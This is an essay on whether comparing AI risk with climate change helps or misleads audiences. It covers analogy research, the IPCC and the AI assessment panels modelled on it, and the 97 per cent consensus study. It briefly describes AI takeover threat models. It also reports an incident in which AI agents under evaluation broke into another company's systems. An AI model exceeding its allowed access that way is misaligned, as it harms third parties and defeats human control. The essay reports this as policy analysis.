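# The Climate Change Analogy for AI Risk and Its Communicative Costs

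## What the climate comparison says about AI

The climate change analogy for AI risk compares two large dangers, a warming climate and artificial intelligence (AI) that people may fail to control. Some people who warn about AI ask for an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed published climate research for governments since 1988. Some cite the share of experts who are worried, as climate campaigners did before them. Others describe AI as a problem that no country can solve alone. The analogy is attractive because nearly everyone has heard of climate change, while few people have a clear picture of what advanced AI might do. But listeners also know many other things about climate change, and they may apply those to AI too.

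### The two problems

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a civilizational scale, up to human extinction. The worry begins with how companies make these systems. Engineers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. Even specialists poorly understand how the resulting model works inside. According to *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a 2024 survey of seven common comparisons, companies are also building agents, which are systems that carry out an instruction over many steps, use tools, and will probably act with increasing autonomy.

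If such an agent came to outperform people at planning and computer work while pursuing a goal nobody intended, people might be unable to stop it. Writers call the fast version of this an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. In the slow version, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Nobody can measure how likely any of this is. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, cites Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%. She also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said in November 2025 that the chance of losing control is above 90% if companies remain free to launch superintelligent systems without a regulator. Both figures are personal judgements, and they are estimates of different things.

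Climate change has a much longer political record. Burning fossil fuels, farming and clearing forests warm the planet by adding heat-trapping gases to the air. Cutting these emissions is a collective-action problem. Every country would gain if all of them made cuts, but a country that cuts its own emissions bears the cost and shares the benefit with the whole world, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the spring of 2023, gives a short history. People began to recognize warming as a potentially serious problem in the 1950s. In 1975 solar panels cost roughly 400 times what they cost in 2023, and oil companies and carmakers firmly opposed any significant action. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, and over the same decades solar power became cheaper than coal.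 In the United States the subject also split the two parties, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use climate change as an analogy for AI risk.

### How an analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how an argument from analogy works. A familiar case, the source, resembles a new one, the target, in certain known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or something like it. The similarities don't guarantee the conclusion, and sometimes they barely support it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on their axes, and in several cases have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have living creatures, but the similarities he listed, though real, have little to do with whether a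 planet can support life.

Reid needed a link, within the source case, between the shared features and the one he wanted to carry over. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse called such a link a vertical relation, to distinguish it from the horizontal resemblance between the two cases. Her distinction gives a way to test the argument that AI may need its own IPCC because it crosses borders, as climate change does, and governments set up a shared scientific panel for climate change. The climate panel reviews published research. *Analysis of key AI analogies* notes that independent academics and public networks lead climate science, whereas private companies drive most AI work. This difference may or may not break the inference, but it needs examining, because the global reach of both problems does not settle the question.

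Listeners do not usually run this test before they draw conclusions. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a review of the psychology, describes how people line up two cases by the relations they share. They then draw a "candidate inference" by projecting onto the new case whatever goes with those relations in the familiar one. People ought to check that the inference does not contradict what they know about the new case, but someone who needed the comparison because AI was unfamiliar has little to check it against. Lining up the cases also helps by making their differences stand out, so a careful speaker can use climate change to point out a contrast with AI.

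Analogies influence policymakers as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies and discusses proposals to model an AI body on the IPCC or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such proposals often implicitly compare AI to climate change or nuclear technology, which affects which AI problems policymakers think need global governance and whether they think a new organization is feasible.

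A communicative cost is a false belief, or a loss of audience, that a comparison produces beyond what the speaker meant to say. Either can occur without the other. A listener might conclude that AI, like the climate, must take a century to do serious damage, though the speaker never argued for that. Another might stop listening at the word "climate", perhaps without forming any false belief. Accuracy gives a speaker some protection against creating false beliefs, but hardly any against losing the audience.

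### Five features side by side

The table compares the problems on five features that affect who should act and when. In the table, "frontier developer" means one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

| Feature | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Billions of people, and the firms and states that supply and govern them | A few frontier developers at present; more may join them |
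| How fast it comes | Over decades to centuries, with some sudden events | Disputed: from a sudden takeover to a loss of influence over years or decades |
| How settled the science is | Strong consensus that warming is real and human-caused; uncertainty about pace and local damage | Researchers disagree about the size and nature of the risk, and have no agreed measure of it |
| Whether the remedy is known | Largely: cut greenhouse gas emissions, with technologies that mostly exist | Disputed: some researchers think a list of known measures would remove much of the risk; others doubt it |
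| Who profits from delay | Fossil-fuel companies, and industries and consumers that avoid the cost of switching | Frontier developers and their investors, users who get the benefits sooner, and states that want a lead |

Five rows are a small selection of the dimensions that matter for governing AI. *Analysis of key AI analogies* counts more than 50 and finds no precedent that closely matches AI across them.

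"Delay" in the last row means delay in adopting safeguards, not slowing the technology itself, which is one of the proposed remedies for AI risk. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that red tape that holds up AI helps safety but also holds back useful applications, while red tape in energy now mostly holds up green projects. The essay doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, whereas clean energy has begun to undercut coal. However, it expects AI safety to cost a trivial sum next to the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. It also notes that many people in the AI industry admit the danger, which few in the fossil-fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history.

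The row on remedies is the hardest to write neutrally. Dahlgren quotes Shlegeris as saying that he once thought the AI problem needed deep new insights but now sees about 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove much of it. Dahlgren concludes that the main obstacle to solving both problems is a lack of political will. For AI, that conclusion depends heavily on whether Shlegeris is right about the 40 measures, whereas climate change already has some working remedies, such as solar farms.

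### Who makes the comparison, and who refuses it

Some writers treat the climate movement as a success to copy. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends a broad coalition, hopeful messages and patient work on organizations that politicians trust. Its model is the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that may direct hundreds of billions of dollars to cutting emissions. The law was well designed partly because of groups that had worked on climate policy for years. This advice is sensible if there are years to carry it out. The essay assumes that the really serious AI risks are medium- to long-term, but it also expects AI to move faster than climate change, possibly much faster.

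*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career getting people and businesses to care about climate change, draws five warnings from mistakes in the same history. One concerns the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which many people came to imagine as a cliff edge although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not already lost. The essay describes a similar fixation in arguments about when artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, will arrive. Climate campaigners also spent years treating adaptation, meaning preparation for harm that prevention does not stop, as surrender, and the essay warns that AI safety advocates could do the same.

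The sharpest disagreement is about how audiences will react. In one online discussion, a participant proposed comparing the AI threat to climate change, as a danger that is not clearly visible yet but that experts expect if the world continues on its present path. The proposer thought the comparison was honest and likely to persuade the left. Another participant rejected it as "extremely partisan-coded". He also complained that people already confuse matters by calling climate change an existential risk, and he expected listeners to dismiss AI risk as a distraction from whatever they already cared about. He preferred a comparison with gain-of-function research, experiments that give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities, because there too scientists create the hazard in a laboratory and promise benefits from it. These predictions about listeners are guesses, but researchers can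 test them.

### Two experiments on explaining climate change

Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017), in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, tested how much analogies change people's minds about climate change itself. In June 2015 they recruited 400 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each a passage to read. One passage likened climate change to a disease, with the reader as the patient's guardian. A second likened preparing for climate change to protecting a house against flood and fire, and a third put the reader on the jury in a trial. A control passage used no analogy. The researchers excluded 47 people who failed a check of which comparison they had read.

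The remaining 353 rated how much the passage had helped them think about climate change. They also answered factual questions about its causes and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that matter for decisions, such as that warming will get worse without action or that nobody can easily predict where and when serious damage will occur. Readers found all three analogies more helpful than the control, and the disease passage did best, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. None of the analogies reliably improved factual knowledge. But conservatives who read the disease passage agreed more strongly than conservatives in the control group on five of the eight measures, while liberals showed no such difference. The difference among conservatives was 0.58 of a point on the possibility of unprecedented catastrophes.

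Conservatives who read the trial passage agreed less than the control group that damage is hard to predict, by 0.74 of a point, although the passage discussed that uncertainty. Perhaps readers expect a trial to end in a definite answer. If the effect is real, it is a communicative cost, because the comparison left readers with a belief its writers were trying to correct. The researchers did not include the trial passage in their second experiment, so the finding comes from one small group.

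That second experiment, in December 2015, compared only the disease passage with the control, among 190 people after exclusions, and added questions about policy. The shift among conservatives did not recur, and the only effect was that liberals became slightly more aware of uncertainty. The passage did not affect whether people wanted to act quickly or wait, or their support for nine policies that ranged from a fuel tax to new nuclear plants. Political ideology predicted both. Raimi and colleagues suggest that the cold weather or the American presidential campaign may have made conservatives less receptive than in June, but they tested neither explanation.

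Pooling the two experiments, Raimi and colleagues found that the disease passage moved average beliefs by less than 0.2 standard deviations on every measure, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. Among conservatives, the effects on five measures ran from 0.22 to 0.30, but for four of them the margin of error included zero. The researchers calculated that a study needs about 250 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, and their largest group had 96. Chance could therefore account for the success in June or for the failure in December. In *Using ‘real life’ analogies to get past scientific uncertainty on climate change*, Hendricks considers the work a promising step but grants that the effect looks weak.

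Readers said both times that the analogy helped, so that result did hold up. In December, however, they answered the policy questions much as the control group did. An audience telling an advocate that the climate comparison "really made it click" is therefore not evidence of persuasion.

Other research finds that metaphors have a larger effect. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which people who read about crime as a beast leaned towards more police, while people who read about crime as a virus leaned towards social reform. The Institute for Law & AI notes that most readers of the virus version still chose law and order, though by a smaller majority. AI may be closer to the crime example than to climate change, because fewer people have fixed opinions about it. If so, a comparison could move opinion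 about AI more than the disease passage did, in either direction.

Raimi and colleagues also explained climate change, on which Americans had taken sides, by comparing it to subjects on which they had not. The climate comparison for AI does the reverse, and a larger sample would not remove that difference.

### What the comparison may cost

The first drawback critics mention is party polarization. A conservative who hears that AI is the next climate change may see it as one of the other party's causes and not consider it further.

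The comparison may also give people false beliefs about the danger itself. Much climate harm builds slowly. *Climate change and longtermism* puts the most likely sea level rise on current policy at 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years. A listener who expects the same pace from AI will think there is plenty of time. Climate campaigns have also taught people that everyone who drives a car or heats a house shares the blame. Applied to AI, this lesson spreads responsibility across billions of users, when at present it falls mainly on a few firms. The comparison may also mislead people about how far experts agree. Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim in order to change what they believe or support. For climate change, it rests on decades of assessed research. A speaker who uses it for AI may suggest firmer agreement than exists,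 and may lose the audience's trust when the disagreements come out.

The comparison may also leave some people who have heard about planetary catastrophe for most of their lives with fatigue or doomism, the impression that nobody can prevent the disaster any longer. Committed environmentalists may see AI risk as a rival for attention and money. And when a speaker uses the comparison to warn about a loss of human control, some listeners will think the subject is AI's own effect on the climate through the electricity that data centres use.

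## The call for an IPCC for AI and the panels that followed

Governments have backed two bodies that assess research on AI, which partly answers the call for an "IPCC for AI". Neither works much like the IPCC, and many of the arguments about them concern features of the IPCC that their founders left out.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Their delegates meet in a plenary, which sets the rules for preparing and approving reports and for handling conflicts of interest. Work on a major report begins when the plenary agrees on an outline. Governments and observer organizations then nominate scientists as authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses from the nominees. The authors are volunteers who keep their usual jobs while they write.

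IPCC authors read published research, mostly from peer-reviewed journals, and judge how strongly it supports each conclusion. They do no new research for the report. They may also use some documents from outside the journals, such as government or company reports, if reviewers can obtain them. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors control the text of the full report, but government delegates review its short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present, until no government objects to the wording. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. The report may describe what a carbon tax would probably achieve, but it does not tell any country to adopt one.

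In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the IPCC's assessment cycle takes six to seven years. He says the long review lets the reports withstand scientific scrutiny, but that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. The procedure is also politically useful, because a government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily claim afterwards that the science is wrong.

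### The 2023 proposal

The best-known plan for an IPCC for AI came partly from the AI industry. In October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) argued that lawmakers needed to understand AI before they regulated it. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was then running another, Inflection AI, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) listed design principles for the panel. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so two of them ran companies whose products the panel would assess.

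Like the IPCC, the proposed panel would gather existing knowledge, draw experts from around the world, report regularly and have no power to regulate. Suleyman considered the IPCC a promising model because it does not conduct primary research or propose policies, and so avoids the conflicts of interest that a more active role brings.

However, the plan left out governments. Suleyman wrote that the panel would work "in the same way" as the IPCC, with computer scientists and researchers in charge instead of political appointees or diplomats. Scientists do write the IPCC's reports, but the organization belongs to its member governments, which also approve the summaries. The proposed name reflects the change by replacing "Intergovernmental" with "International".

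The panel would also need different evidence from the IPCC, including information that only AI companies have. Suleyman and colleagues proposed to protect intellectual property so that companies would "feel comfortable sharing information at a high level of detail". They limited the panel to safety and security and asked it to estimate when AI would reach particular milestones. They also wanted it to help produce measurements where agreed ones did not exist, which is closer to original research than anything the IPCC does. They left funding, international support and ways to avoid politicization for further discussion.

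Other proposals started from the IPCC but gave the new body more to do. Mulgan and Siddarth described a Global AI Observatory that would work much faster than the IPCC. It would keep a worldwide database of AI incidents and a register of important systems, and it might offer governments model laws, which the IPCC does not do. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, compared the IPCC and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as models for research on AI risk. He judged an IPCC for AI more feasible because it needs less money and AI researchers are already scattered across many institutions, but he thought neither model was a perfect fit.

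### What governments built

At the end of the November 2023 summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that like-minded governments had agreed to set up an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The project became the International AI Safety Report. The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, covered only general-purpose AI, systems that can do many different tasks. It reviewed the evidence on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and which technical methods might reduce those risks.

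Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, both led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Over 100 independent experts wrote the International AI Safety Report (2025), according to its own description. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. When a moderator at a February 2026 session asked what had changed between the two editions, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

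Separately, a group of UN advisers asked in September 2024 for a scientific panel modeled on the IPCC, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. Governments accepted the idea that month and then spent nearly a year negotiating the details. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

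The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. It must publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy, and may add shorter thematic briefs.

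The General Assembly appointed the panel's first members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They first met in March, and on 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members warned that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

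| | IPCC | Proposed IPAIS (2023) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and possible responses; no policy prescriptions | AI capabilities, their likely progress, and safety and security risks; no regulatory power | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and technical ways to reduce the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI; no policy prescriptions |
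| Role of governments | They are the members, agree on the outline, nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Readers, with no say over the findings | They nominate advisers, who comment but do not approve | They appoint the experts and hear updates, but do not approve the text |
| Sources | Published research, mostly peer-reviewed | Public information, plus whatever companies agree to share | Existing research, including preprints and company documents | Existing research, including preprints and company documents |
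| Cycle | Six to seven years | "Regularly"; no interval set | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |
| Output | Long assessments, each with a summary that governments have approved | Evaluations, forecasts and shared benchmarks | One report per edition | An annual report and thematic briefs |

The Safety Report kept the narrow subject called for in 2023. The UN panel gained a permanent place in the UN system but took on a much wider subject in return. Its July report covers seven areas, including education, farming, children's safety and culture, so catastrophic AI risk takes up only part of it. The ban on military topics narrows that part further. The panel's members treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside their mandate where it touches on the military, although biological weapons are among the main ways people fear AI could help cause mass deaths.

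### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Climate researchers can check one another's conclusions because weather stations, satellites and ice cores provide records that many independent groups can study. AI developers can keep their test results, training methods and models private. Frazier cites John Etchemendy of Stanford University, who says that private actors hold a disproportionate share of the data and computing power that AI research requires. The IPCC reviews published literature, and this method works less well when much of the important evidence is unpublished.

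The 2023 proposal for an IPCC for AI relied on companies confiding in a body they trusted. Suleyman thought a respected panel could create an expectation of openness even before any law required it, and could use public information where companies refused access. Almost three years later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that some laws now require disclosure, but that government experts still mainly see the test data that developers choose to show them. Its members concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". They also found that companies had produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025.

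The report's nearly 400 references include many preprints, which no journal has yet reviewed, as well as safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a technical report by Anthropic on one of its own models. An up-to-date report could hardly do without these documents, but a reader who hears "IPCC" will probably expect the evidence to be more independent than this.

The founding resolution limits the panel to existing research and gives it no right to demand anything from companies. Its members can point out what is missing, and they recommend independent testing like that of medicines and aircraft, but someone else has to make companies accept it. This objection is therefore strong against a panel working alone, but weaker where laws require developers to disclose information that a panel could then assess.

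### Speed and scrutiny

A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. A report started in 2020 would have come out well after ChatGPT but followed an outline written before it. Defenders of the panel model agree, but say an AI panel doesn't have to copy the schedule. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a yearly report, with working groups that would publish twice a year and whenever something urgent came up. The UN resolution adopted the yearly report and allowed for urgent briefs.

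The panel used that freedom within months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

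For comparison, the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming appeared almost three years after governments asked for it. The AI panel works faster, but Oweke notes that its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released this brief as an advance unedited version. The members also drafted the annual report in only three months, and described it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. They affirmed broad agreement with its findings, but were not each expected to endorse every point. Companies unhappy with a finding would have good reason to look for errors in a hurried brief, and an error could lose the panel the kind of trust that the IPCC has built over decades.

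A faster schedule also wouldn't solve a harder problem, which the July report calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists they may be too late to act. Frazier argues that research should take priority over regulation for now, and he uses car safety to show the risk of regulating first. For decades, lawmakers wrote rules in response to accident reports that often lacked critical information. Crash tests later gave them better evidence. This is a reasonable argument for research on harms that consist of many small events, such as car crashes, but it is much weaker for a harm that might happen once. In that case, a panel is useful only if governments are willing to act on incomplete findings, and anyone who prefers to wait can always ask for another report first.

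### With governments or without them

People in power may not read a panel's reports, however good, if it ignores governments, but a panel that answers to governments may have trouble publishing anything they dislike. The IPCC manages this tradeoff by giving governments and scientists separate tasks. But because it works by consensus, a few determined delegations can still delay a summary for days or weaken its wording.

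Morse and colleagues proposed an approval process in which no single government could veto a report. A council of 40 member states would approve each annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' words would also take a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of the full council is 27 votes, so blocking a report would take at least 14 states. The proposal gives governments enough of a stake to take the findings seriously, and it seems a better compromise than either the IPCC's rule or no vote at all.

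The UN chose not to have a vote. Oweke recounts that developing countries asked for a modest link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. He negotiated for the developing countries, which may colour his account. Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, he writes, they settled for a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should make its rules. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments set its rules.

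When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, a US representative objected, saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," the Inquirer reported. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The panel can only publish, so no country cedes authority to it. But the objection matters because, by the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters. China has another 15 per cent. Each country has two of the 40 members, the most the rules allow.

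Leaving governments out protected the text from a veto, but it did not win over the United States, the government whose cooperation matters most. An approval vote probably would not have done so either. American delegates have helped approve the IPCC's summaries since the beginning, but American politicians still disputed the science.

There are some signs of influence elsewhere. On the day of the September brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Finland and Norway had led the work on the declaration, so the brief is very unlikely to have caused it, but António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, publicly supported both documents. Bengio also addressed the Security Council that month. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that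 he was the only speaker there from outside the industry, apart from the countries' representatives.

### Capture, from two directions

The earliest objection came from the political right. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, repeats criticisms that the climate panel's reports are too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. The institute feared that an AI panel would have the same faults and might even gain the power to approve new models before companies sell them.

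The charge of pessimism is hard to reconcile with the line-by-line approval of the IPCC's summaries, because oil-exporting countries take part and have good reason to tone the text down. The charge of stacking has more substance as a warning, because whoever picks an assessment's writers has some influence over it. The UN's limits on nationality and employer reduce that danger but don't remove it, since one office still draws up the list. To counter pressure to conform, Morse and colleagues suggest that experts include every credible position. The July report does this on at least one subject, citing both an American study in which employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms and Danish data that show almost no effect. Neither the Safety Report's writers nor the UN panel can approve or forbid anything, so the feared licensing power never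 arrived.

Other critics worry about the AI industry's influence. Morse and colleagues wanted to bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. The UN resolution requires only disclosure, and by Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have primary jobs at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The panel names four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without them. This arrangement falls well short of the stable funding that the 2023 authors thought necessary for independence.

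Such ties are a reason to read the findings carefully, but they do not show that the findings are wrong. A panel controlled by the industry would probably not have written that safety depends on developers' goodwill. Still, a stern warning about catastrophe would not reassure some critics, who think that talk of losing control helps the companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from ordinary harms. The IPS Journal article makes a related complaint that nobody at the Security Council meeting briefed the members on jobs or inequality.

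In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) finds a subtler bias in the July report's language. The report defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio traces this wording through earlier definitions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union, and argues that policies informed by a document that obscures human accountability will obscure it too. He is right about the definition. But the report also has a section on how few companies build frontier models, and he quotes a line from it attributing harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Politicians could miss the companies' role if they read only the definition, but probably not if they read the executive summary.

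### A target for populists

Another worry is that politicians who resent international institutions can attack a global scientific body whatever it finds. People who raise this concern argue that building something like the IPCC today, when many voters distrust both scientists and the UN, would make AI look like another partisan issue like climate change. Few of them think the IPCC caused the party split over climate change.

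Defenders of the comparison point to the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, which governments founded in 2012 without provoking a comparable fight. The example is weak because biodiversity is barely an issue in American national politics, and nobody gains much by attacking a body that voters have never heard of. AI is already far more prominent. The American objection of February 2026, which cited foreign regimes and lost authority, fits the worry that the comparison invites political attacks quite well. But the US representative complained about authoritarian influence and the selection process, not about any likeness to the climate panel, and an administration with those views would probably have opposed a UN body under any name.

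### What the name tells an audience

"IPCC for AI" is convenient shorthand among diplomats, who know what the IPCC does and can argue about which parts to keep. The comparison also reaches newspaper readers. When the UN panel's members were newly appointed, an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily explained that the panel aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. Most readers know only a few things about the IPCC, and some of those do not apply.

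Readers may think of the IPCC as the final authority on climate change. The Star's 2024 report on the UN advisers called the IPCC's reports "the last word" on the subject. The AI panel's members describe their work as a snapshot that they will have to revise, and their task includes recording where scientists disagree. Readers who expect the last word from the AI panel may take a preliminary finding as settled, or feel misled when the next edition changes it.

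The name also suggests that governments endorse the findings, which is true of the IPCC's summaries but not of either AI body. It may also suggest that the panel exists to sound an alarm. Desmarais (2026) introduced the panel under the headline *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, though the panel's mandate gives opportunities the same standing as risks. Guterres, by contrast, presented it as a source of "less hype, less fear". The comparison could also discourage listeners, since the IPCC has published assessments for more than three decades and global emissions are higher than when it began.

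These costs are small when the speaker adds a sentence explaining, for example, that the panel reports every year, has no power over companies and does not need governments to approve its text. With that explanation, the IPCC name adds little for a general audience, and "a UN science panel on AI" would work as well without evoking climate politics.

The demands have since moved beyond what the IPCC does. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Bengio's signature is awkward for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which may not prescribe policy, even though its members serve in a personal capacity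 and can sign what they like. In November 2026 Guterres urged governments at a summit in Barbados to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The panel's next annual report will go to governments in New York in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*.

The panel's members have looked to fields other than climate for practical safeguards. When they published the September brief, Qinghua Lu, an engineer on the panel, said aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. In each of those fields, investigators can examine a particular product and ask its maker what went wrong.

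## The 97 per cent message and expert agreement on AI

A scientific panel may need hundreds of pages to set out what researchers agree on, and most people will never read them. Climate campaigners instead say that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. People who warn about AI would understandably like a similarly short message, but the climate figure measures something rather specific and has changed opinion less than its fame suggests.

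### What the 97 per cent counts

The best-known source of the 97 per cent figure is a project by volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website about climate science. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, collected 11,944 peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched the search terms "global warming" or "global climate change". Two raters read the title and abstract of each paper without seeing who had written it. They recorded whether the abstract endorsed the view that people are causing global warming, rejected it or took no position, counting implicit endorsements as well as explicit ones. The raters at first disagreed on a third of these judgements. After comparing their reasons they still disagreed on 16 per cent, and another person settled those.

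Of the abstracts, 66.4 per cent took no position, 32.6 per cent endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7 per cent rejected it and 0.3 per cent called the cause uncertain. The 97 per cent figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position (32.6 divided by 33.6), although campaigners usually present it as a share of scientists.

Cook and colleagues defended the suspicious-looking step of dropping two-thirds of their sample by explaining that scientists seldom restate what everybody in their field accepts. They checked this by asking authors to rate their own full papers. Among the 2,142 papers rated this way, the share with no position fell to 35.5 per cent, and 97.2 per cent of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14 per cent of the authors replied, which would be a serious weakness if the result rested on their replies alone. But the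 count of abstracts did not depend on replies, and separate surveys of publishing climate scientists had already found agreement of 97 to 98 per cent. A critical *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) faulted the team for not testing whether some raters judged differently from others and for not explaining how they kept the raters independent, but accepted that the study would be the best available estimate once the team had cleared this up.

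The agreement is narrow, because an abstract could count as an endorsement without covering how bad the damage will be or what governments should do about it.

### The gateway belief model

In Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, the project's leader, John Cook, gave his reason for publicizing the figure. If people think scientists disagree, he said, "we might as well wait until the scientists work it out". The fullest version of this idea comes from van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. In their model, when people perceive more agreement among scientists, they become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. These beliefs make them worry more, and belief and worry together raise their support for action.

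To test the model, the researchers recruited 1,104 Americans online. Everyone estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, and rated their own beliefs, worry and support for action on scales from 0 to 100. Ten groups then saw a version of the 97 per cent message, such as a plain sentence or a pie chart, while a control group read unrelated news. Everyone answered the questions again afterwards. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points relative to the control group.

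The researchers next estimated how strongly each step in the model was associated with the next. Each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08 points more. Adding up every route through the model, including those that run from belief to worry, gives about 0.04 points of support for each point of perceived agreement. If the model is right, a single message that raises perceived agreement by 12.8 points should therefore add only about half a point of support on a 100-point scale.

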